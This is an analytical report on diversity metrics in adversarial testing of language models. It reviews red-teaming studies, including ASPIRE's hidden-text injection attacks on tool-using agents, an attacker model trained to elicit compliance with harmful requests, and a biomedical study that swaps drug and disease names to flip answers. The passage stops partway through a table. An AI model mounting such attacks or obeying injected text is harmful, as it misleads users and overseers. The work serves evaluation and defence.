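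Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, developed a measure for machine learning that needs only the collected items and a similarity function. They put the similarities between all $n$ items into a matrix $K$, divide it by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$ of the result. These eigenvalues are never negative and sum to 1, so the formula can treat them like shares:

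$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 if all items are identical and $n$ if they are completely dissimilar. If repeats of an item have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are the ordinary shares and the score equals the order-1 effective number. For the lopsided collection, that is 8.6.

Friedman and Dieng criticise the average dissimilarity between pairs, which is still a common measure of diversity. Like the Gini–Simpson index, it hardly rises once a collection is diverse. It also ignores correlations between features. Suppose two objects have a similarity of 1 if they share both colour and shape, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. Two red circles and two blue squares have an average dissimilarity of 0.5. A set containing a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square has the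 same average, although it has four kinds of object instead of two. The Vendi score is 2.0 for the first set and 2.8 for the second, while Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 2 for both.

The Vendi score can also weight small variations more heavily than Leinster and Cobbold's measure does. For 100 variants of one phrase with pairwise similarities of 0.9, the Vendi score is 2.2 and their measure is 1.1, because the 100 small differences add up in the Vendi score. Their measure is closer to the result of merging the variants. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of other orders. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, while the version of infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates, so it would be the best suited to detecting one dominant phrase.

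### Diversity measures in red teaming

Red teams attack a system on its developer's behalf to find weaknesses before others exploit them. A red team that repeats one working attack can have a high success rate while revealing only one weakness. Two studies from late 2026 therefore measure the diversity of attacks as well as their success.

In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) test AI agents, which are models that read outside content and take actions with software tools. Their program, also called ASPIRE, looks for cases where text hidden in that content makes the agent do something harmful. They classify each vulnerability by its consequence, the method of manipulation and where the text was hidden, and count each distinct combination once. One part of the program explores new possibilities, and another builds on promising ones. Their results show that success rate and breadth can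 favour different methods. Without the exploring part, ASPIRE succeeded in 45.5% of its tests but found only 24 unique vulnerabilities, while without the other part it succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The full program succeeded in 52.4% and found 96.

They also measured how evenly the vulnerabilities were spread over the categories, using the corrected Gini–Simpson index and normalised entropy, which is $H$ divided by its maximum, $\ln K$, for $K$ categories. The table shows the results for each attacking model, with vulnerabilities categorised by consequence, such as data destruction. The last column converts the Gini–Simpson index into an effective number.

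| Attacking model | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson index | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.903 | 0.736 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.874 | 0.709 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.770 | 0.623 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.593 | 0.475 | 1.9 |

The effective number makes the differences clearer. Gemini 3.7 Flash found vulnerabilities in the equivalent of about four equally common categories, twice as many as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, although its index was only about 1.5 times as high. For methods of manipulation, all four models had an effective number of about 3.

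Normalised entropy measures evenness rather than the number of categories. If $K$ is the number of different items observed, the varied collection and the five-item collection both score 1. He et al. instead define $K$ as the number of valid categories, which makes comparisons within their study fairer. But their results would not be comparable with those from a study with a longer or shorter list of categories.

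These figures measure the breadth of testing. The formula counts unique vulnerabilities, so a combination that succeeded twenty times counts the same as one that succeeded once. ASPIRE also writes new text for each test. The low score for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite means it kept finding the same kinds of harm, but it may have used different text every time. The index does not show whether any one text would work in other situations.

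Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measures the diversity of the attacks themselves while a model learns to produce them. The attacking model writes messages intended to make a second model comply with harmful requests, and its training rewards only success. The second model also trains to resist the attacks. After each update, the attacker writes eight messages for each of 26 requests. An encoder turns each message into a vector, and Tava averages the cosine distance, a measure of how far two vectors differ in direction, over all pairs of messages for the same request. If $d_b(u)$ is the average for request $b$ after $u$ updates, the share of the original diversity that remains is

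$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

In three training runs, this ratio fell to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 updates, though in one run it first rose to 1.66. Over the same period, the share of requests for which the attacker's first message succeeded against the untrained version of the second model rose from 4% to 85%, from 0% to 58% and from 0% to 77%.

Part of the decline may come from longer messages, since the encoder tends to place long messages closer together. The average length roughly doubled in two runs. When Tava compared only messages of similar length, the ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, still below 1 but with wider margins of error. Tava also looked at the results before deciding when to stop training, which could make the decline look more certain than it is.

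Different diversity measures can lead to different conclusions about the same runs. Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven broad strategies. In the first run, one strategy accounted for 79% of the successes at the last update, and the entropy over the final four updates corresponds to about two equally common strategies. In the third run, the leading strategy accounted for only 32%, and the entropy corresponds to roughly four. Yet the average distances between messages fell by almost the same proportion in both runs. By the end, only 13% to 21% of pairs were near-duplicates. Messages can therefore become more alike on average without becoming copies of each other or converging on one strategy.

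Tava's ratio does not measure reuse either, because it compares only messages for the same request. An attacker that used one fixed phrase for every request would have a ratio of zero. So would an attacker that wrote a different message for each request and repeated it eight times, even if none of those messages worked on any other request. An attacker that rotated among eight very different phrases, each effective on every request, could have a high ratio. Distinguishing these cases would require testing the wording that succeeded on one request against the others.

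## The biomedical study that read low diversity as a sign of universality

In the February 2024 version of their study, *Zero-shot sampling of adversarial entities in biomedical question answering*, Xian, Lee and colleagues proposed using the Gini–Simpson index to recognise a universal attack. They changed one wrong option in each of several thousand medical exam questions, recorded which changes made a language model answer incorrectly, and calculated how varied the successful replacement names were. They published the final version later that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, under a new title and with tests that allowed several attempts per question.

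### Changing one wrong option

Exam writers call the correct option in a multiple-choice question the key and the wrong options distractors. The attack replaces a drug name in one distractor with another drug name, or a disease name with another disease name. The patient's history, the question and the key stay the same. The attack succeeds if the model chose the key before the change and chooses any other option afterwards, whether or not that option contains the new name.

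In one example, a 73-year-old man has chest pain that comes on with exertion and goes away with rest, and the model has to choose his medication. It correctly chose option B, which includes metoprolol and a statin. The attack then replaced metoprolol in option C with N-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar. The model switched to option D, although the attack had not changed the text of B or D.

The researchers took over 9,300 questions from MedQA-USMLE, which is used to assess medical students in the United States, and over 3,800 from MedMCQA, which draws on medical exams in India. MedQA questions usually describe a patient at length, while MedMCQA questions are short. Software found the drug and disease names in the distractors and sorted the questions accordingly, without a manual check. If a question had several suitable distractors, the attack replaced the name closest in meaning to the correct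 answer.

The new names came from two public databases, one of over 2,300 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and the other of over 9,800 diseases. Each new name always replaces one of the same kind, drug or disease, so a grammar checker or a filter for off-topic text would probably not flag the change, but a doctor might well notice an amino sugar among heart medicines.

The models, all from before 2025, include Google's Flan-T5 family (250 million to 11 billion parameters), the related Flan-UL2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and two models with extra medical training, MedAlpaca-7B and Palmyra-Med-20B. The prompts asked for an answer without an explanation and gave no worked examples. Several models were poor at the task. Flan-T5-xl, with 3 billion parameters, correctly answered 31.8% of the MedQA drug questions and 26.1% of the MedMCQA disease questions, while guessing among four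 options would give 25%. The results may therefore not carry over to current models.

Some of the published examples don't meet the definition of a successful attack. In a question that asks for a drug that works as a sedative, the attack replaces the correct answer, zolpidem, with N-acetylglucosamine, which leaves no correct option. In two other examples, the model's original answer was already wrong. In one of them, about a man with the signs of an opioid overdose, it had chosen phentolamine instead of naloxone. These may be mistakes in preparing the examples, but if similar cases entered the totals, they inflated the success rates.

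In another example, the correct answer is open to doubt. The question asks which finding would suggest a different cause for a woman's overactive thyroid, and "nonpuerperal galactorrhea" (milk production unrelated to childbirth) replaces "fine tremor" as an answer option. The model chose the new option, and a doctor could defend that choice because galactorrhea can be a sign of a pituitary tumour, which can also cause an overactive thyroid.

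### Sampling names by distance

Trying all 9,800 disease names on 1,000 questions would take 9.8 million queries. Xian and colleagues instead drew names at random, with probabilities that depend on how far each name is from the key. They embedded each name with CODER, a language model trained on medical terms, and measured the distances between embeddings. For a key $k$ and a possible replacement $e_j$, $h(k, e_j)$ is the cosine distance between their embeddings (one minus the cosine of the angle between them).

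The probability of drawing name $e_j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{h(k, e_j)^n}{\sum_i h(k, e_i)^n}$$

where the sum runs over every name on the list except the key itself. The attacker chooses the exponent $n$. If $n$ is negative, names close to the key are more likely. If $n$ is zero, every name has the same probability, which is ordinary uniform sampling. If $n$ is positive, distant names are more likely.

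Suppose the list has only three names, at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from the key. The table shows the probability of drawing each one, in percent.

| $n$ | Name at 0.2 | Name at 0.4 | Name at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 96.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 57.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 96.9 |

As $n$ grows, the farthest name's probability approaches 1. Dividing every distance in the formula by the largest one leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives the farthest name a value of 1, which stays 1 at any power. Every other name has a value below 1, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Similarly, the nearest name's probability approaches 1 when $n$ is very negative.

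The researchers tried values of $n$ from −50 to 50. Such large exponents are useful because distances in a long list of names can be close together. At $n = 50$, a name at a distance of 0.90 is about 1.7 times as likely as one at 0.89, and about 360 times as likely as one at 0.80.

The sampling doesn't need access to the attacked model's parameters, because the distances come from CODER. Xian and colleagues used the same embedding for every model, so a given question, name list and $n$ always produced the same probabilities. The distances are measured from the correct answer, so a "far" name is one that CODER represents very differently from that answer. It could still be a common name or one that fits the patient's symptoms.

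### One attempt per question

The next table shows success rates for a single attempt, in percent. "Near" is the best result for a negative $n$, and "far" is the best result for a positive $n$.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy before attack | Uniform | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | MedQA, drugs | 31.8 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Flan-T5-xl | MedMCQA, diseases | 26.1 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 31.8 |
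| Flan-UL2 | MedMCQA, drugs | 41.6 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | MedQA, drugs | 43.8 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| MedAlpaca-7B | MedQA, drugs | 46.0 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | MedMCQA, diseases | 66.1 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 17.1 |

Uniform sampling already succeeded fairly often, so much of the effect comes from replacing the name with any other name. In the February version, near names did better than uniform sampling in all 28 combinations of model and question set. Far names did better than uniform sampling in 25, worse in two and the same in one. Near names beat far names in 23 combinations. The clearest exception is Flan-T5-xl on the MedMCQA disease questions, where far names succeeded on 31.8% and near names on 25.7%.

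Some of these differences are too small to mean much. For Flan-T5-xl on the MedQA drug questions, far names succeeded on 10.7% and uniform sampling on 10.4%. The researchers tried many values of $n$ and reported the best one in each direction, while uniform sampling has nothing to tune. Picking the best of many noisy results could produce a 0.3-point gap even if distance made no difference. It would not easily explain larger gaps, such as 23.6% against 13.2%.

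The attack covered only questions that the model had answered correctly, so a new name could turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse. This is how Flan-T5-xl's accuracy on the disease questions could fall to 17.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, the model wasn't simply guessing after each change, because picking one of the four options at random would have made 75% of its correct answers wrong.

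Larger models in the Flan-T5 family were generally less vulnerable. Medical training had no consistent effect. The larger of the two medical models was more vulnerable. With near names, the attack succeeded on 23.6% of the MedMCQA disease questions against Palmyra-Med-20B and on 15.6% against MedAlpaca-7B.

### Diverse near names and recurring far names

Near and far names both fool the models, but the successful near names are much more varied. Xian and colleagues calculated the Gini–Simpson index of the successful names at each value of $n$. The index was high when the sampling favoured near names and dropped sharply when $n$ was large and positive. They call this the "two-regime effect" and found it in almost all the models and on both question collections, though its strength varied.

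The drop means that a few far names accounted for a large share of the successful attacks. The researchers ranked the names by how often each appeared in these attacks. The top drug names included N-acetylglucosamine and technetium Tc 99m exametazime, a radioactive substance for medical imaging. The most frequent disease names were those of rare conditions and of syndromes caused by missing pieces of chromosomes. These names dominated the results for all the models.

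Xian and colleagues concluded that the index measures how reusable the names are. They used it as "a proxy indicator for the universal adversarial attack regime" and cited Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' work on images and Wallace and colleagues' work on triggers. In their interpretation, a few names recur because each works on many questions, and they recur in every model because they also transfer between models.

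The attacker can calculate the index in seconds from the list of successful names, without the extra queries needed to measure reusability directly. But a name's place in the ranking also depends on how often the sampling rule selected it. The earlier studies that Xian and colleagues cite tested each perturbation or trigger on a whole set of new inputs.

No later study seems to have compared the index with a direct measurement of reusability. The red-teaming studies by He and colleagues and by Tava used diversity only to describe how broad or repetitive the attacks were.

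### Confusable names and obscure names

Xian and colleagues suggest a separate explanation for each regime. A name close to the key may work because the model has trouble telling the two apart. In one of their examples, the key is "diabetes II" (type 2 diabetes) and the new distractor is "diabetes".

Models make this kind of mistake on other questions too. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) examined errors on general questions whose accompanying text contained misleading details. In 29.9% of the errors, the model picked the wrong name, date or place of the right type, such as "2017" instead of "2019" when the text mentioned both years. This was the second most common cause of error, after confusion over negation. The result makes the explanation more plausible, though the study did not test whether models confuse two names more often when they are closer in an embedding.

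Some near names may be too close to the key to count as wrong. "Diabetes" is vaguer than "diabetes II" but is still true of the patient. The February version also describes successful near names with improper spellings, such as a missing possessive. If the key is "Crohn's disease" and the new distractor is "Crohn disease", the question has two correct options, and a model that chooses the new one has made no medical error. The sampling excludes the key but might not exclude a variant spelling of it. If this happened often, the success rates for near names overstate how easily the models make errors.

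The suggested cause for far names is obscurity, similar to the rarity explanation for replacement words. Most people have never heard of the top-ranked names, which fits this idea. In one example, the model correctly attributed a young athlete's heart condition to a gene mutation, but switched to "Muller barth menger syndrome" when that name replaced "viral infection".

However, distance from the key doesn't measure obscurity, since a common drug for an unrelated condition could also be far from it. Separating the two would require comparing rare and common names at the same distance. People would also expect far names to make a question easier, because the attack replaces the distractor most similar to the key with one that is easy to rule out.

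If the model confuses the new name with the correct answer, it should choose the new name. An obscure name could instead disturb the comparison between the other options, as in the chest pain example, where the model rejected both the correct answer and the option with N-acetylglucosamine. The success rate counts both outcomes equally. Splitting the successes by whether the model chose the new name would help test the two explanations, because the model should choose near names more often than far ones.

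Xian and colleagues used a sentence encoder to measure how much the new name in each successful attack changed the meaning of the whole prompt. The prompts stayed very similar, as expected when only one name changes in a long question. The similarity was slightly higher for near names than for far names, but it was usually lowest around $n = 0$ and rose again as $n$ became more positive. If far names worked because they were the most out of place in the question, one might expect the similarity to keep falling as $n$ rose. The encoder may measure relatedness differently from CODER, or it may be insensitive to a single unfamiliar name.

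The study also measured how much each part of the prompt influenced the model's answer, using Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the parts of the input. The token with the highest value usually corresponded to the option the model chose, both before and after the attack. Someone using these values to check an answer would therefore see apparent support for the wrong option. The values changed most in the text close to the new name, so the name affected how the model processed the question. This doesn't show whether the cause was confusion, obscurity or something else.

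### Eight attempts per question

The final version of the study allowed up to eight attempts on each question and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. Near names did better than uniform sampling in all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions. Far names did worse than uniform sampling in six of the combinations. The table shows the success rates for those six, in percent.

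| Model | Questions | Uniform | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | MedQA, diseases | 27.2 | 38.8 | 24.8 |
| Flan-UL2 | MedQA, drugs | 22.5 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| Flan-UL2 | MedMCQA, drugs | 26.4 | 35.6 | 22.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | MedMCQA, diseases | 39.2 | 49.5 | 31.6 |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | MedQA, diseases | 33.2 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | MedMCQA, diseases | 41.1 | 48.4 | 39.6 |

Far names fell behind because additional attempts helped them less. For Flan-UL2 on the MedMCQA disease questions, they succeeded on 17.6% with one attempt, against 15.7% for uniform sampling, but were 7.6 points behind with eight attempts. For Flan-T5-xl on the same questions, far names had the highest success rate of the three with one attempt. With eight, they succeeded on 49.0%, barely more than the 47.1% for uniform sampling and well below the 61.7% for near names.

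Low diversity may explain part of this. If the sampling strongly favours a few names, the attacker keeps drawing names that have already failed on the same question. In the example with three names, at $n = 5$, eight independent draws have a 78% chance of all giving the farthest name. Under uniform sampling, eight draws have an 88% chance of including all three. Xian and colleagues similarly attribute the result to where the successful names lie in the embedding space and to the sampling's bias towards one region.

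Even with uniform sampling, eight attempts fool Flan-T5-xl on only 47.1% of the MedMCQA disease questions, whereas eight independent attempts with the same 23.8% success rate would fool it on 89%. Repeated names can't explain the gap, because eight uniform draws from 9,800 names are almost always different. Some questions must be much harder to flip than others, as the additive model predicts for questions with large margins.

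The researchers also compared their method with DiscreteZOO, an attack that uses some of its queries to estimate which direction in the embedding space would harm the model most. When both methods used CODER, near sampling had the higher success rate in 14 of the 16 combinations. When DiscreteZOO used GTE-base, a general-purpose embedding, near sampling with CODER did better in 15. When sampling used GTE-base instead of CODER, its advantage over DiscreteZOO shrank for Flan-T5-xl on the MedMCQA disease questions and reversed for MedAlpaca-7B on the MedQA ones. Which names count as near or far depends on the embedding, so the list of recurring names could also change with it.

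A simpler version of the attack tries the eight nearest names in order, or the eight farthest, instead of drawing names at random. In the two cases that Xian and colleagues plotted, these fixed lists performed about as well as random sampling by distance. Since the eight farthest names are all different, drawing the same name more than once can't fully explain why additional attempts help far sampling so little. The farthest names may also tend to fool a model on the same questions, so a second name adds few new successes.

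## Does low diversity show that an attack is universal?

Xian and colleagues infer that an attack is universal when its successes have low diversity. They reason that an attacker who keeps searching should record a universal item many times, which lowers the Gini–Simpson index. This shortcut is convenient because it needs only a log of successes.

Low diversity sometimes does show that an attack is universal. Suppose an attacker tries each of 21 names on the same 100 questions. One name succeeds on 90 questions, and each of the other 20 succeeds on one. The diversity index for these 110 successes is 0.33.

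But the argument shows only that universal items can produce a low index. A low index can also have several other causes, and inferring universality requires ruling them out. The counterexamples and test below are original to this report, although published experiments bear on how likely each counterexample is.

### Attempts and successes

Let $q_j$ be the share of all attempts that use item $j$, and $r_j$ the share of those attempts that succeed. The item's share of the successes is then

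$$p_j = \frac{q_j\, r_j}{\sum_i q_i\, r_i}$$

The index depends only on the shares $p_j$, so trying an item twice as often has the same effect as doubling its success rate. If every item has the same success rate $r$, then $r$ cancels and $p_j = q_j$, so the successes are exactly as concentrated as the attempts.

Suppose an attacker tries one name on 80 questions and 20 other names on one question each, and every name succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker can expect eight successes from the frequent name and two from the others combined. If two different names supply those two, the index of the successes is $1 - (0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.34$. The index of the attempts is 0.358, so nearly all of the concentration was already present in the attempts. The index of the successes is almost the same as the 0.33 in the earlier example, but no name works on more than a tenth of the questions.

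A universal attack can also have high diversity. If 50 names each fool the model on 90% of questions and the attacker uses them equally often, the diversity index is 0.98. This case is plausible because image classifiers have many universal perturbations, and the five best trigger words for entailment pairs were almost equally effective.

A single universal name can go unnoticed. Suppose an attacker draws uniformly from 9,800 disease names, and that one name succeeds on 90% of questions and each of the others on 10%. The universal name then accounts for about 0.09% of the successes, and the index is 0.9999. An attacker who made one attempt on each of 1,000 questions would probably never draw that name.

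| Case | Index of attempts | Index of successes | Best item's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 names tried equally, one strong | 0.95 | 0.33 | 90% |
| One name tried 80 times, 20 tried once | 0.36 | 0.34 | 10% |
| 50 strong names tried equally | 0.98 | 0.98 | 90% |
| 9,800 names tried equally, one strong | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 90% |

The claim that an attacker will record a universal item many times therefore assumes that the attacker tries it many times. Some searches return to items that have worked before, but sampling by distance doesn't, because its probabilities depend only on the embedding and not on whether a name has succeeded.

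### Names that are far from every answer

Far sampling could easily produce the lopsided attempts in the second row of the table. For each question it favours the names farthest from the correct answer. If the same few names are farthest from most answers, the attacker will keep trying them.

Searches for the farthest point often return the same result from many different starting points, as Curtin and Gardner (2016) observe in *Fast approximate furthest neighbors with data-dependent hashing*. A single point that is far enough from all the others is the farthest neighbour of every one of them. A point can't become the nearest neighbour of all the others just by being in an unusual place.

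For each point in several datasets, Curtin and Gardner ranked the other points by distance. The points farthest from the centre of the data tended to rank as farthest from most other points. Their search method therefore stores a short list of outlying points, typically 2 to 75, and compares each new query only with those. They found the results acceptable on most datasets, though some were only rough approximations.

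Xian and colleagues measured cosine distance, which ignores a vector's length, so a name can't be an outlier just because its vector is long. But it can point in an unusual direction. If $\hat{e}$ is the name's embedding scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average of the answers' embeddings scaled the same way, the name's average distance from the answers is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} h(k, e) = 1 - \hat{e} \cdot \mu$$

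where $K$ is the number of answers. The names with the smallest $\hat{e} \cdot \mu$ are the farthest on average. This matters most if $\mu$ is long, which happens when the answers' embeddings share a common direction. Language models often produce such embeddings. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, note that a few directions shared by all the embeddings dominate the cosine similarities between them, and remove the strongest before comparing sentences. Nobody seems to have reported how strong this effect is in CODER, the embedding that Xian and colleagues used.

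A simplified example shows how quickly attempts can concentrate on one name. Suppose 9,799 disease names are each 0.64 away from every answer, and one odd name is 0.94 away. The odd name accounts for 0.5% of draws at $n = 10$, 18% at $n = 20$ and 91% at $n = 30$. The index of the attempts falls from nearly 1 to 0.97 and then to 0.17. If all the names were equally effective, the index of the successes would fall in the same way. This resembles the sharp drop that Xian and colleagues found at large positive exponents, but no name in the example is universal.

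Near sampling is just as selective for any one question, but its successes can be varied because the disease closest to "type 2 diabetes" is usually not the one closest to "asthma". The geometry of the embedding alone could therefore explain the difference in diversity between near and far names.

Near sampling can also repeat names, though usually less severely. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others. The average is always $k$, but in data with many dimensions, some points appear on far more lists than others. The paper calls these points hubs, and points on few or no lists antihubs. For 10,000 random points with coordinates spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the skewness of the counts (zero for a symmetrical distribution) was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100.

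They found the same tendency in most of 50 real datasets, including text collections. The rank correlation between the number of dimensions and the skewness was 0.62. Hubs didn't appear when they used cosine distance on normally distributed random data, so an embedding with many dimensions doesn't necessarily have hubs.

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that hubs arise because distances between points become almost equal in spaces with many dimensions. A point slightly closer to the centre than most then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, although it is still far from all of them. Being a nearest neighbour therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful closeness, and a successful near name may be a hub that the model is not especially likely to confuse with the answer. Hubs can't have dominated the near names in the biomedical study, though,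 since the index there stayed high.

Anyone with the embeddings can check for repeated names without querying the attacked model. *GICDM* (2026) describes two measures of hubness: how often the top 1% of points appear on neighbour lists relative to the average point, and the share of points that appear on no list. Both measures also work for lists of the farthest names. Among 9,800 disease names, the top 1% is 98 names, and if those names filled every list, they would appear 100 times as often as average. Xian and colleagues released their code and data, so this check should be feasible.

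### Success rates of far names

If the recurring far names worked on most questions, far sampling should have a high success rate. In the final version of the study, its best rates with one attempt per question ranged from 8.8% to 31.8%, depending on the model and the questions. Each was the highest rate across several exponents, so the rates at the exponents with the lowest diversity were no higher.

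These rates also limit how reusable a frequent name can be. If sampling succeeds on a share $R$ of all attempts, the successes of any one name can't exceed the total, so

$$r_j \leq \frac{R}{q_j}$$

Far sampling succeeded on 10.7% of GPT-3.5's drug questions. If one name had made up half of all the attempts, it would have succeeded on at most 21% of the questions where the attacker tried it. This limit is too loose to help with rarely tried names, since a name that made up a tenth of the attempts could have succeeded every time.

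Most success rates for far names were also close to those for uniform sampling, as one would expect if the recurring names were no better than average. The clearest exceptions are the MedMCQA disease questions, where far names beat uniform sampling by 8 percentage points against Flan-T5-xl and by almost 9 against the larger Flan-T5-xxl. The far names probably do have some advantage there, but their success rates are still well below 50%.

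The same far names recur in every model. Xian and colleagues took this as a sign of transfer, but the shared embedding alone could produce it. A name that succeeds 10% of the time on every model would top every list if the attacker tried it often enough.

### Questions that flip easily

Repeated successes may also come from the questions themselves. If a model is nearly undecided between two options, almost any change to the prompt may alter its answer, which then counts as a success for whichever name the attacker tried. If many questions are like this, even an ineffective name will have many successes.

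Changing the order of the options tests this idea well because it adds no misleading content. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave two small Qwen3 models the same questions with the options in eight different orders and counted how often the chosen option differed between two orders. They grouped the questions by the gap in probability between the two most likely options. For the smaller model, the answers differed in 72% of comparisons where the gap was smallest and in none where it was largest. For the larger model, the figures were 70% and 2%. Two random guesses among four options would differ 75% of the time, so the models' answers were hardly more stable than guesses where the gap was smallest.

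Khan and colleagues point out that the relationship holds partly by construction, since a small shift is enough to change the answer when the gap is small. The point about attacks still holds, because the same is true when a new name causes the shift.

Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern on MedQA, one of the two question collections that Xian and colleagues used. They added one irrelevant sentence to each patient's history, chosen to suggest a wrong option. In one example, the patient's aunt mentions a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model's answer changes from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the altered questions and judged that the added sentence never changed the correct answer. On the full set, the accuracy of nine open models fell by 19 to 32 percentage points.

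To see which questions were vulnerable, Hong and colleagues took the ones that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had originally answered correctly and divided them into quarters by the original margin between the correct option and the one the sentence suggested. Depending on the model and the kind of sentence, 57% to 78% of answers switched to the suggested option in the quarter with the smallest margins, compared with 10% to 25% in the quarter with the largest.

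The item still matters, since some confident answers changed too. Suggesting the most promising wrong option instead of a random one lowered accuracy by several points, and choosing the most effective wording lowered it by several more. The strongest sentences pushed the model towards their target even without the patient's history, which suggests part of their effect doesn't depend on the case.

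Fragile questions may also explain how an unrelated far name can succeed. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models on 175 medical questions that require an image. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because the wrong options became easier to rule out. Without the image, the same replacements lowered its accuracy from 37.7% to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. Unrelated options therefore helped the model when it had the information it needed and hurt it when it was relying on other clues. The attack on drug and disease names changes only one option, but its successes with far names may likewise come mostly from questions that the model had answered correctly without knowing the answer.

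Extra attempts with uniformly drawn names may have helped so little against Flan-T5-xl on the MedMCQA disease questions because only some of the questions are fragile. If 47% of the questions each flip under half of all names and the rest never flip, one name succeeds on about 24% of questions and eight names on about 47%, which matches the observed rates. Other patterns would also fit, but under this one all the names could be equally effective.

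Model accuracy is only a rough guide to how many questions are fragile. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that, across the settings it compared, more accurate models changed their answers much less often when the options were reordered, with a rank correlation of −0.95. But the most accurate model in the biomedical study, a medical version of Llama 3, answered 82.7% of its drug questions correctly, and uniformly drawn names still changed 10.4% of those correct answers. Flan-T5-xl had the same rate on the MedQA drug questions, with an accuracy of only 31.8%.

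A text's fragility also depends on the attack. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, ranked texts by how large a change in meaning each attack needed to fool a classifier. The rankings for two word-replacement attacks had a correlation below 0.2. Each of four attacks fooled the classifiers on 61% to 85% of film reviews, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. The classifier's confidence was a poor predictor of which texts were easiest to attack.

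This is good evidence against the idea that a fixed set of fragile inputs fails under any attack. Raina and Gales attribute the disagreement to the attacks' different rules about which replacements they allow. Names drawn from one list and placed in the same option differ much less than these attacks do, so they are more likely to succeed on the same questions. Still, the best way to find the fragile questions is to test each question with ordinary names from the same list, since the margin alone may miss some.

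### Short logs and early stopping

A short log can make an ordinary item look reusable by chance. Suppose an attacker tries 20 names ten times each, and every name has a true success rate of 10%. The chance that at least one name succeeds three or more times is 77%. If the attacker then picks the most successful name, its apparent success rate will often be 30% or more. Trying the name on new questions would reveal the error.

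Attacks that stop at the first success leave out even more, because they never try the remaining replacements. Suppose an attacker tries the same eight names in the same order on 100 questions, and each name would flip the answers to the same 30. The first name gets all 30 successes, so the index is zero, the lowest possible value, although all eight names are equally effective.

In their attacks with up to eight attempts, Xian and colleagues stopped at the first success and removed each failed name from the list for that question, so a name could recur only on different questions. Repeated draws of a failed name therefore can't explain why extra attempts helped far sampling so little. The likelier explanation is that different far names tend to flip the same questions.

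### A better test of universality

The simplest improvement is to record attempts as well as successes. Dividing successes by attempts gives each item's success rate, which is 10% for every name in the example with 80 attempts. It also helps to compare the order-2 effective numbers for attempts and successes. In that example they are 1.6 and 1.5, so the model's answers added almost no concentration. In the example with 21 equally tried names, the effective number falls from 21 for attempts to 1.5 for successes, which shows that one name succeeded more often than the others.

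These success rates can still mislead if the attacker tries different names on different kinds of question. Far sampling tries a name mainly on questions whose answers are far from it. When the sampling probabilities are known, as they are here, an analyst can correct for this. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability of drawing name $j$ on question $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if the name succeeds and 0 if it fails. With one attempt on each of $N$ questions, an unbiased estimate of the name's success rate on all of them is

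$$\hat{r}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,:\, j \text{ drawn}} \frac{A_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}$$

If the attacker had a 1% chance of drawing the name for a question, a success on that question counts 100 times, because it represents 100 similar questions on which the attacker mostly drew other names. The correction needs no new queries, but it is very imprecise for names the attacker was unlikely to draw.

A crossed test avoids the problem by trying every item on the same inputs. The attacker or auditor tries the names that appeared most often in the log, and a control group drawn at random from the same list, on new questions that the model answers correctly. Each name replaces the same wrong option, and a person removes any replacement that creates a second correct answer. With 50 recurring names, 50 controls and 500 questions, this takes 50,000 queries, far fewer than trying the whole list would take.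 If a name succeeds on half of the 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points.

The result is a success matrix like the one Xu and colleagues used. The average of each column is that item's reusability. A made-up matrix with six inputs and four items shows how to read it.

| Input | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
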